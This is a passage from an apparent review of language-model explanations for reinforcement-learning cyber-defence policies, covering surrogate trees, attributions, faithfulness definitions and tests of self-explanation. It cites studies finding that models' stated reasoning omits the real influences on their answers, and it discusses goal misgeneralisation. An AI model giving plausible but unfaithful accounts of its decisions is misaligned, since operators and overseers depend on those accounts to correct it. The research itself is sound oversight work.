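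The 90% accuracy figure covers only the general strategy, and each figure for ambiguous moves comes from 20 cases. For ambiguous Search moves, explanations correctly identified the room the agent was heading for in only 35% of cases. The path also contains only the tests behind the current action. When a Rescue agent was about to complete its immediate goal, GPT-4 predicted the following move correctly 40% of the time when given the path and 75% when given past states and actions.

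The policies in these accuracy tests were also hand-written programs, because Zhang and colleagues needed to know the true strategy to mark the explanations, and nobody could have read it off a neural network. But a program that consistently follows one strategy should be easier for a tree to imitate, and easier to describe in a sentence, than a policy that has learned a mixture of behaviours. Even so, the trees for the Search engineer and medic matched the programs' actions only 83% and 88% of the time. Trees for two other games, Pacman and BabyAI, reached 78% and 75%.

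The models are also old, as GPT-4's accuracy figures appeared in an earlier version of the study, Zhang, Guo and colleagues' *Understanding Your Agent* (2023). A current model might recognise the Search strategy from the past states and actions, which probably contained enough information. But even a better model would have to guess without any record of the agent's behaviour.

The 2023 version also lets users ask follow-up questions, such as what the agent would have done if a room had contained something else. The language model predicts the answers itself, but running the policy on the altered state would be more reliable.

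### What the participants understood

In the 2025 study, twenty-nine people, mostly university students, watched an agent move through the rooms and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation and predicted again. Some explanations came from the decision-path method, some from past states and actions, and some from a human expert. Others were plain template versions of the path.

Participants predicted the next action significantly better with the decision-path explanations than with no explanation, with an odds ratio of about 4. If half the predictions had been right without an explanation, this would correspond to 80% with a decision-path explanation. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 1.5 to 11 based on its standard error, or 60% to 92% in the same example. The main text also gives odds ratios of about 14 against the explanations from past states and actions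 and 18 against the templates. An appendix assigns the same three numbers differently, with 14 for no explanation and 4 for the templates. Participants predicted best with the decision-path explanations in both versions, but the size of each advantage is uncertain.

A second look at the animation might have improved people's predictions regardless of the text. But participants also had a second look when they were given explanations from past states and actions, so this can't easily explain why the decision-path explanations did better than those. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the decision-path explanations and the human expert's. However, in only 16 cases did one lead to a right prediction and the other to a wrong one, so this is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

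In a separate task, participants compared pairs of explanations and rated which was more helpful, and their preferences did not follow accuracy. They preferred the human expert's explanations to those from the decision path, and the decision-path explanations to the templates. But they showed no significant preference between the decision-path explanations and the much less accurate ones from past states and actions. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that one of these less accurate explanations didn't fit the agent's strategy, yet rated it as good or better because it could have been true of some other agent. Asking operators which explanation they prefer would therefore be a poor way to choose an explainer.

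Participants also marked anything they thought was false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly related to the actual hallucinations, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. This is plausible, but the data are too limited to show that people lack this ability. The odds ratio was 1.62, and given its standard error, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 10.

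Zhang and colleagues state that a post-hoc method cannot guarantee that its explanations are faithful to the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful for its purpose and audience. That seems reasonable for someone who needs to predict a teammate's next move, but a reviewer who has to find out why a policy shut down a factory needs a more faithful explanation.

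### A decision path for the operational server

Suppose developers train a decision tree to imitate the policy that recommends restoring the operational server. The tree's path for today's alert might check that the alert is on the operational server, that it includes signs of root access, and that the backup is available. The language model could then write that the policy restored the server because of the signs of root access. If the path had instead checked whether more than ten steps had passed since the last restore, the model could write that the restore was due. This clearly improves on the rationale in the first section, which would have read the same in both cases.

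However, the path shows how the tree chose an action, and the tree can match the policy's actions for a different reason. Suppose, in an invented set of 100 alerts, that the policy restores the server on a schedule and otherwise tries Remove. The scripted attacker usually gains root access shortly before a restore is due, so a tree that tests for root access will nearly always choose the same action as the policy.

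| Signs of root access | Restore due | Alerts | Policy | Tree | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80 | Restore | Restore | Signs of root access |
| No | No | 16 | Remove | Remove | No signs of root access |
| Yes | No | 2 | Remove | Restore | None |
| No | Yes | 2 | Restore | Remove | None |

The tree agrees with the policy on 96 of the 100 alerts, and the explanation is wrong on all 96. The last two rows have no explanation because Zhang and colleagues' software generates one only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. This precaution is sensible, since a path in the tree that ends in Remove cannot explain why the policy chose Restore, but here it leaves out the explanation for the four alerts that would have revealed the tree's mistake.

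Developers could log every disagreement and look for a pattern. In this example, the four alerts would point quite clearly to the schedule. Developers could also use the simulator to generate more alerts in which root access and the schedule don't coincide, then retrain the tree. An operator who sees only the finished explanations can't do this.

Each path ends in a single action, so it also leaves out the policy's probabilities. The tree would give the same path to Restore whether the policy had assigned it a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. The method also needs structured inputs. It could work with a table of alerts and machines, but Zhang and colleagues' version could not take raw images, such as satellite photographs. They expect it to fail on tasks that require specialised knowledge the language model lacks, which may include some military tasks.

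### Feature attributions and the Luxembourg benchmark

*Feature attributions*, like the LIME scores in the Canadian comparison of teaching methods, estimate how much each input contributed to a choice. Belouadah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg calculated them directly from the policy using integrated gradients. This method moves in steps from a neutral baseline input to the real one and adds up how strongly the policy's output responds to each feature along the way.

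They tested how well language models could turn these scores into explanations for two PPO policies, one that balances a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole) and one that lands a small spacecraft by firing its engines (Lunar Lander). The main prompt contained the state, the action, the attributions, a description of how the engines or forces work and a list of common mistakes. They compared three ways of producing the explanation.

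In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the language model works through the state and the attributions step by step, then writes its answer. In *Monte Carlo tree search*, it also criticises its answer, writes a new version and grades the result. The software continues from the most promising version for four rounds. Each version's grade is the average of its mean score and its lowest score, so one bad evaluation counts heavily. In *fine-tuning*, the model first trains on 500 explanations per game that OpenAI's o1-preview generated and the team checked by hand.

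Human experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness and for fidelity. Soundness means that the explanation correctly describes what the action does and how it serves the agent's goal. Fidelity means that it mentions the features with the highest attributions. The average soundness scores for Lunar Lander, the harder game, were as follows.

| Language model | Chain of thought | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
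|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Fidelity scores were nearly the same, and scores for Cartpole were generally higher. Tree search helped the larger general-purpose models, while the smaller ones gained more from fine-tuning. The smallest model improved from 0.48 to 1.90, which is encouraging for military units that must run software on local hardware. But it learned from o1-preview's explanations of the same two games, so this doesn't show that it could explain a new policy. The test set also had only 15 states per game.

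Two models that reason at length before answering scored at or near the maximum with an ordinary prompt, and all the models in the table are old by late 2026. So turning a list of attributions into a correct paragraph about a simple, well-known game no longer looks like the main difficulty. The models may have benefited from already knowing the games, and an obfuscated version of Lunar Lander can help test this.

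The fidelity score is also a weaker test than its name implies. The prompt included the attributions, so a language model could score well by repeating the largest ones in a sensible sentence. The score doesn't measure whether integrated gradients identified the right features.

The scoring could penalise a true explanation. A rationale that contradicts the agent's objective gets 0 for soundness, which automatically makes its fidelity score 0 too. If a lander fired an engine because of a learned quirk that pushed it away from the pad, an accurate description of the quirk could score 0 on both, while a sensible but false reason might score better. Such quirks are among the most important things for an explanation of a defence policy to reveal.

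Belouadah and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the human experts. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, voted on each score for Lunar Lander. They matched the experts on 76.3% of the soundness scores, with a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.63. The paper's abstract gives a higher kappa of 0.77.

The language models matched 76.3% of the experts' scores, only slightly better than the 74.7% that a judge would have matched by always answering "2", the top score for soundness, which the experts gave to 148 of the 198 explanations. The models recognised just one of the 12 borderline explanations. They did better when the team added deliberately flawed explanations, catching 76 of 95 unsound ones, but they still rated nine of the 95 as fully sound. A panel like this could help to screen drafts, but it should not be the only check on explanations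 that go to commanders.

### Value estimates and simulated alternatives

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a system that can answer questions about which inputs mattered, estimate what an action will achieve, and simulate the alternatives. Its five components all run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A coordinator reads the user's question and selects an analysis tool. A coder writes any program the tool needs, an evaluator checks it, and a debugger suggests repairs. An explainer then describes the results in prose.

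The test policy controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks. It has to keep the two lower tanks at set levels, and each pump affects more than one tank. To explain an action by its expected outcome, TalkToAgent runs the policy forward in a simulator and splits the expected return by time and by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ]

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The sums run over reward components k and time steps t. The same calculation for the operational server, at a 10% chance of root access, gives the following losses.

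| Source of the loss | Restore now | Remove first |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a Restore | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Attacker holds the server | 0 | −0.20 |
| Impact on the server | 0 | −0.99 |
| Total | −1.00 | −1.29 |

A language model could usefully explain from this table that restoring the server always incurs a penalty, but that most of the expected loss from trying Remove first comes from a possible attack on the server. An operator could check each number against the simulator's rules. But the table would be identical for a policy that restores the server on a schedule. The table therefore justifies the recommendation without identifying what led the policy to it, much like the critic that Vallabhaneni and colleagues use to check investigative steps.

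TalkToAgent can simulate alternatives in three ways. A user can specify an action, such as setting a pump to 2.5 volts for a period. A user can also ask for a different style of control. For "more conservative", the system takes only part of each change that the policy makes:

new action = previous new action + α × (policy's action − previous new action)

With α = 0.3, a pump at 2 volts moves to 2.6 when the policy outputs 4. Finally, a user can ask about an entirely different policy, such as one that switches the pumps between two settings, and the coder writes it as a program.

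In one case, the policy briefly let the level in a lower tank move away from its target, which a user might take for a mistake. TalkToAgent simulated the opposite behaviour, which removed the problem in that tank but made it worse in the other and reduced overall performance. The explainer correctly linked this to how the tanks share water. A staff comparing courses of action would probably find such a simulation more useful than a general statement that the policy balances several goals.

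Kim and colleagues tested the system's handling of questions more thoroughly than its explanations. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of analysis for 97.5% of 90 test questions. The debugger substantially reduced the number of failed attempts to write alternative policies. They inspected a few of the explanations and judged them accurate. They ran no user study, so it is unknown whether the text helps anyone understand or supervise the policy.

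The simulated alternatives also inherit the simulator's faults. If the original CAGE simulator fails to trigger a penalty that a real attack would cause, a run with Remove will look safer than it is, and the language model will describe that result as fluently as it would an accurate one.

To find out what the policy responded to, the developer has to change the observation, as LangXRL does, because changing the action shows only that action's consequences.

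## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to a policy

An explanation can be convincing without stating what determined the policy's choice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore argued that researchers should measure faithfulness separately from plausibility. They traced the term to 1985 but found that many researchers still confused the two properties or did not state which one they were testing. They suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge reads an explanation of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes it describes how the program reached that prediction.

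Jacovi and Goldberg describe faithfulness as accuracy about a model's reasoning process, and they admit that the field has no standard account of what that process is. Two conditions, adapted from tests they describe for explanations that highlight words in a text, make the idea more exact for a policy.

1. If a developer changes all the factors that the explanation names, the policy's choice changes.
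2. If a developer changes only factors that the explanation leaves out, the choice stays the same.

Suppose the policy restores the operational server on a schedule, but the displayed rationale mentions only signs of root access. The policy still chooses Restore when those signs are deleted from the observation, so the rationale fails the first condition. Changing the schedule changes the policy's choice, so the rationale also fails the second condition.

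### What faithfulness is not

In the next table, an intruder has root access on the operational server, the alert shows it, and the policy restores the server only because a restore is due. Each sentence in the table has one property and lacks another.

| Property | A sentence that has it | What the sentence lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The policy restored the server because a restore was due. | Justification: the schedule is no reason to prefer Restore to Remove |
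| Plausibility | The policy restored the server because the alert showed root access. | Faithfulness: the policy would have restored it anyway |
| Factual correctness | The alert came from the operational server. | Justification: this would be equally true if Remove were enough |
| Justification | Remove fails against root access, and losing this server would cost more than a restore. | Faithfulness: these facts played no part in the choice |
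| Usefulness | This policy's restores are usually unnecessary when only one sensor has raised an alert. | Faithfulness: it does not state why the policy chose Restore |

A factually correct explanation can still mislead people about the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not common there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered no.

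A faithful explanation can also describe a policy that is wrong about the world. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that faithfulness concerns only the model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not show how the world works, because the model may predict outcomes from correlations alone. If a faithful explanation shows that the policy restores servers after three failed logins, an analyst should not conclude that three failed logins indicate root access. The analyst would need separate evidence for that, such as forensic reports on past intrusions.

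For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out judging faithfulness by whether the model's answers are correct. A good test must score a true account of a bad decision as faithful. The Luxembourg benchmark in the previous section fails this requirement. *Why2Speak* (2026) similarly warns that stated reasons do not become more faithful just because they match the correct labels more often after training. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human ratings of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

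Usefulness is easy to mistake for faithfulness because researchers can measure it in a realistic task. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but every highlight would misrepresent which words influenced the answer.

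### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. The second kind of explanation is an algorithm that gives values for the activations (the numbers inside the network) at each layer. It is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that those values are close to the real ones. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), post-hoc methods typically aim only for behavioural faithfulness.

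Faithfulness can also be defined for text that a policy produces before it acts. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving policies that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name the manoeuvre and then output a path for the car. The text is *mechanistically* faithful if the path depends on the camera images only through the text. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the images show a clear lane ahead.

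Most of the subgoal designs described earlier are unlikely to meet this demanding standard, because the policy also receives the current observation.

Testing mechanistic faithfulness requires experiments on the policy, so Foutter and colleagues use a behavioural substitute that needs only a record of what the policy observed, wrote and did. They check five pairs of items for consistency, such as the scene and its description, or the justification and the path. Each check scores 1 or 0, and the product of the five scores is 1 only if every pair is consistent.

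They prove that mechanistically faithful text always passes, but the proof assumes that words mean the same to the policy as to the reader. A policy that had learned to restore a server whenever the text contained "Remove" would depend entirely on the text and still fail the check. Even with this assumption, text that passes may not be mechanistically faithful. A policy could write "the alert suggests root access, so restore the server" and then restore it without having used the text to choose that action.

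### Predicting what the policy will do next

Another approach asks what a reader can do with the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how a model will behave on related inputs. They measure this with the *normalised simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

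Suppose a reader sees today's alert and the policy's choice, then predicts what the policy would choose on 100 slightly different alerts. If the reader gets 70 right without the explanation and 85 right with it, errors fall from 30 to 15, so the gain is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. A gain of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative gain means the explanation made them worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise holds that a faithful explanation should tell the reader what would change the behaviour.

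This approach has the advantage that nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds right. But how well an explanation helps people predict a policy doesn't always show how faithful it is. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, yet people can predict almost nothing from it. A statement such as "this policy restores the server in nine cases out of ten" could also improve predictions a great deal without giving any reason for the policy's decisions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses much the same kind of test to measure usefulness, which seems to be what matters to an operator.

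Tests on outputs are also limited when a language model writes both the decision and the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the argument that such tests measure only whether the model is consistent with itself, because they do not check whether the same internal computation produced both texts.

### Two policies that restore the same server

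Suppose that in training the attacker always gains root access on the operational server, which is always labelled OP-SERVER, and never on any other machine. The *compromise policy* restores any machine that shows signs of root access and uses Remove on other infected machines. The *label policy* restores the machine labelled OP-SERVER and uses Remove on the others. Both policies restore the server in every training state and earn the same reward. A technician then renames the server PLANT-07, and the attacker behaves as before.

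| Machine | Root access | Compromise policy | Label policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP-SERVER, in training | Yes | Restore | Restore |
| Any user's machine, in training | No | Remove | Remove |
| PLANT-07, after the renaming | Yes | Restore | Remove |

The label policy's Remove fails, which leaves the attacker in control of the server.

The explanation "The policy restored the server because of the root access" is faithful to the compromise policy but false of the label policy. Before the renaming, no record of their actions could distinguish the two policies, and a reader who believed the explanation would predict every action of both correctly. A decision tree could test for either root access or the label and agree with both policies in every training state. Which test it used might depend on something as trivial as the order of the columns in the data.

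The example also shows a problem with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A test that applied this assumption to the training states would penalise an explainer for giving these two policies different explanations, as a correct explainer should. The assumption is safer if "the same predictions" covers every possible input, including renamed servers, but then no finite test could establish that two models make the same predictions.

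Real policies can diverge in this way. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) verified that 82 policies for a simulated taxi behaved identically. The policies still differed in which inputs seemed to matter most, and some of them diverged when the taxi had more jobs to complete. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that had always found a coin at the far end of a video-game level and kept running to the end after the coin had moved.

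Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such a stand-in when it is easier to learn than the real goal. A fixed label is probably easier to learn than a pattern of intrusion across several sensors. The label policy is therefore plausible, especially since the Canadian team's language-model adviser favoured machines with "enterprise" in their names.

### The sceptical argument

The two policies suggest a general argument against ever trusting an explanation of a policy.

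1. A faithful explanation names whatever fixed the policy's choice.
2. The explainer has access only to the policy's behaviour, or to a surrogate model.
3. Different reasons can produce the same behaviour.
4. Therefore, nobody can know whether the explanation is faithful.

One can accept the first premise but deny that anyone needs faithfulness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model's explanations of its own decisions can help people even when the explanations' faithfulness is questionable. They recommend treating such an explanation as an argument to evaluate, rather than as an account of the model's reasoning. For example, an operator who reads that the alert shows root access can check the alert. If the claim is true, restoring the server is a good decision whatever the policy's reason was.

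Information about a policy can be useful without giving reasons for the policy's actions. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) proposes showing people what a policy does in the states where its choice matters most, so that they know when to take control.

In the server example, however, this would help only until the renaming. An operator who had seen the label policy restore the compromised server every time would have approved it. A useful explanation may be enough for an operator deciding whether to accept today's recommendation, but one deciding whether to rely on the policy in new conditions needs to know what it responds to. Herrewijnen and colleagues partly concede this, since they also hold that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

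The second premise is the weakest, at least for a developer who has the policy's weights. It does describe many systems. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, takes its reasons from a surrogate decision tree, but it also notes that the surrogate is unnecessary if the policy is itself a decision tree. The decision path is then the policy's actual calculation. For a neural policy, developers can give the explainer feature attributions or readings of the network's activations. If the policy is a language model, it may have some access to its own internals. Mayne and colleagues infer this because a model's own explanations support slightly better predictions of its behaviour.

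Information can be present in a network without affecting its choice, so access to internals is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. For example, the label policy might well encode signs of root access in its activations even if they don't affect its choice. The language model may also ignore or distort the evidence in its prompt. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a standard for part of this problem. Experimenters control a known cause of the decision and test whether it influences the computation that produces the explanation, regardless of whether the text mentions that cause.

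The third premise is true, but developers can often tell the possible reasons apart by experiment. In the server example, they only have to change the label in the observation and run the policy again. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) automates this kind of test for environments with discrete states. It finds the smallest changes to a state that would alter the policy's action, and it queries the policy directly instead of a surrogate. Applied to the original server, it should return the label for one policy and the signs of root access for the other.

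Such experiments can miss a reason if they change one thing at a time. A third policy might restore any machine that has either root access or the label OP-SERVER. If a machine has both, changing only the label or deleting only the signs of root access would leave the choice at Restore, although the two together fully determine it. A developer has to change both to see their effect. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are 435 pairs to try, which is easy for a small policy, but there are over a billion combinations in total.

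An experiment can distinguish only between reasons that would lead the agent to act differently in it. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the agent ran to the end of the level, which fitted both "move right" and "go to the tall wall". They needed further experiments to favour the first.

The sceptic is right that when two possible causes always occur together, a log of ordinary operation can't show which one the policy responded to. An outside reviewer who has only the log may be unable to find out, but a developer with the policy and a simulator may still be able to learn something. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness unproductive, because every explanation simplifies and some input will eventually reveal a difference between the explanation and the model. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or group of similar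 inputs. For the server, it would be valuable to know that the explanation holds under any label, even if nobody has tested it on a different network.

### Why average agreement misleads

Developers of surrogate models often report *fidelity*, the share of states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the policy. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) measures it this way for policies with discrete actions, and *ReShap* (2026) still reports action agreement for each of its surrogates.

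Suppose a decision tree matches the policy in 950 of 1,000 test states. The choice is critical in 40 of the 1,000 states, and 20 of the tree's 50 mismatches occur in those 40.

| States | Number | Errors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Other | 960 | 30 | 96.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

The tree agrees with the policy in 50% of the critical states, and choosing at random between Restore and Remove could do as well. An operator who hears "95% agreement" would reasonably expect the tree to be a better guide to the policy than that. The 50% is uncertain, because with only 40 critical states the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

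In the previous section's VIPER example, a wrong choice loses 11.87 points with root access and 1 point without. If the critical states are the ones with root access and the tree acted in the policy's place, its 20 critical errors would lose about 237 points and its other 30 errors would lose 30. About 89% of the loss would come from 4% of the states, which the average agreement doesn't show. Weighting each state by these losses lowers the overall agreement to 81%. This average reflects the damage better, but it still doesn't show that agreement in the critical states is only 50%.

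*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), which introduced the VIPER method, shows mathematically that a decision tree's extra losses, compared with the policy it imitates, are at most proportional to the length of the task, provided that the tree is highly accurate in critical states. Developers should therefore report the agreement between tree and policy in those states separately.

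The same applies to explanations in prose. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) converts a language model's explanations into explicit rules so that they can be scored systematically. A developer could run a rule such as "restore any machine with signs of root access" beside the policy and count how often the two choose the same action. But this rule would match the label policy in every training state, including every critical one, so even perfect agreement does not establish faithfulness unless the test states distinguish between the possible reasons for an action.

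### What each design could claim at best

Advice during training could at best explain how a policy learned a behaviour, and only if a policy trained without the advice lacks that behaviour. It would not show whether the policy now responds to root access or to the label, because restoring the server would have earned the same bonus in both cases.

Text that comes before the action can be considered one of its causes if changing the text changes the action, as with the subgoals described earlier. It can be considered the whole explanation only if the alert affects the action only through that text.

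An explanation written after the action can at best be an accurate report. A log alone can only support the claim that the explanation fits what the policy has done so far. A surrogate can support the claim that the explanation predicts the policy's actions in the kinds of state where developers have checked that the surrogate and the policy agree. If developers change the observation and rerun the policy itself, they could show that it would not have restored the server without the signs of root access, and that it would have restored it under any label they tried.

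## Tests of whether explanations are faithful

Some researchers have tested language models that explain another agent's behaviour, and others have tested models that explain their own decisions. Pooling the results would be a mistake, because a separate explainer has only the information about the agent's policy that its prompt contains, while a model that explains itself may have some access to the computation behind its answer.

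### When a language model explains another agent

The Luxembourg benchmark did not show whether language models explained Lunar Lander well because they already knew the game. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), several of them at the Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, studied this question in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* They trained agents to play Lunar Lander and Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes and sometimes slips sideways.

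The team collected 91 distinct failures, 47 from Frozen Lake and 44 from Lunar Lander. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explained each failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a long prompt that added the game's documentation, for a total of 546 explanations. The Frozen Lake prompt showed the last move and the map before and after it. The Lunar Lander prompt listed the last 50 states, actions and rewards.

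The team then disguised Lunar Lander by removing every mention of its name and reversing the representation of the state, and collected another 132 explanations. GPT-5 graded all the explanations for correctness, helpfulness, relevance, coherence, conciseness and adherence to the prompt. It graded correctness by comparing each explanation with one a person had supplied. One of the researchers also read every graded explanation and found the grades mostly reliable, though GPT-5 graded very short answers too highly.

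Overall scores held steady or rose slightly under the disguise. The biggest gains were in conciseness and adherence to the prompt. Correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 but rose for DeepSeek-R1.

The correctness of GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 fell when the name Lunar Lander was removed, as one would expect if they had relied partly on prior knowledge of the game. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues favour this interpretation and suggest that DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the data it was given. But the differences were modest, and the team concedes that the change may not have suppressed the models' prior knowledge. A model trained on enough material about the game might recognise it from eight numbers per step and a final reward of −100. Correctness could also have fallen because removing the name removed the information that the object is a spacecraft that has to land gently, which a correct explanation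 may need.

GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 made more errors when explaining the disguised game than the famous one, yet GPT-5 graded their explanations of the disguised game as more concise and at least as helpful. This is worrying for defence because a unit's own network is more like the disguised game, since hardly any training text describes it. GPT-5 was also grading itself, which could have inflated its narrow lead over DeepSeek-R1, but any such bias matters less when comparing one model's scores with and without the disguise.

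The study does not show that any of the models identified why the policy chose its actions, because the prompts asked only why the agent failed. In the sample Frozen Lake prompt, the agent stands beside a hole, moves right and falls in. "It moved right into a hole" correctly explains the failure but does not explain why the policy moved right. The team says that the quality of the policies is mostly irrelevant to the study. That is fair for explanations of failures, but it also means that an explanation can score highly without reflecting what the policy had learned.

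The same gap would appear in the server example. After the technician renames the server, the label policy uses Remove, and the attacker keeps control. A language model could correctly write that the defence failed because Remove does not work against root access. That explanation would deserve a high score for correctness even if it didn't mention that the policy responds to the label.

Other researchers give the language model evidence whose correct reading is known and check its text against that reading. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three largest SHAP values behind each of 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education, and had the models turn them into prose. SHAP measures an input's contribution to a decision by averaging it over all combinations of the other inputs. Particular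 values in a person's profile sometimes led the models to make plausible but false statements.

The team also told the language models a person's sex, age or race, withheld it, or replaced it with a different one. The predictor had never used these attributes, so the correct explanation stayed the same. But when the prompts disclosed them, the models gave some groups less explanation or a more negative one. A defence developer could use this design by changing a detail that the policy never receives, such as the name of the unit that owns the server. If the stated reasons change, the language model caused the difference.

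Software can do part of this checking. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* extracts the rank, sign and value that a text gives for each feature, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction. This catches errors in how the text reports the attributions, but not errors in the attributions themselves.

No published study seems to have tested a language-model explainer on a trained reinforcement-learning policy whose reasons for acting the experimenters already knew. Zhang and colleagues came closest in their ambiguous-move test, but they used hand-written programs instead of trained policies. A developer could check some explanations fairly easily in a simulator by training a policy whose observations leave out all signs of root access. The policy cannot respond to those signs directly, so if an explainer that reads the full alert writes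 that the policy restored the server because of them, the explanation is false.

### When a model explains its own decision

Experiments on self-explanation are more relevant to designs in which a language model reasons before it acts, such as Becker and Rose's planner. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) describe the early work in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models' explanations omitted features that had influenced their answers. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues deleted parts of a model's written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, and found that answers did not reliably depend on the reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in 2025.

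Many of these tests insert a cue meant to bias the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests are becoming less useful because the cues seldom change newer models' answers. They cite Anthropic, which acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for faithful reasoning.

Their alternative uses the simulatability gain from the previous section. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair generally differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age. Each of 18 language models made a decision about the first case and explained it. Five predictor models then guessed that model's decision about the second case, with and without the explanation.

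Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, correcting between 11% and 36.5% of their wrong predictions and raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusions also held when the predictors read a model's working instead of the explanation it wrote for users.

A gain can fall below 100% because a model gives different answers to the same question, as well as because its explanations are unfaithful. For Qwen3-32B, one of the 18 models, a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

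In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

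| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which is decent evidence that they contain some self-knowledge. But explanations from a model with no access to the original computation gave around nine-tenths of the benefit. This seems encouraging for separate explainers, though it may not carry over to a trained policy. Two language models have probably learned similar ideas about heart disease from similar text, whereas a network defender trained in a simulator may rely on a machine's label, which another model would have no basis for inferring.

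The gain also varied widely around the average: it was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly warns that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. A good result on medical questions would therefore be weak support for trusting the same model's reasons for a military plan.

### Training a model to give faithful reasons

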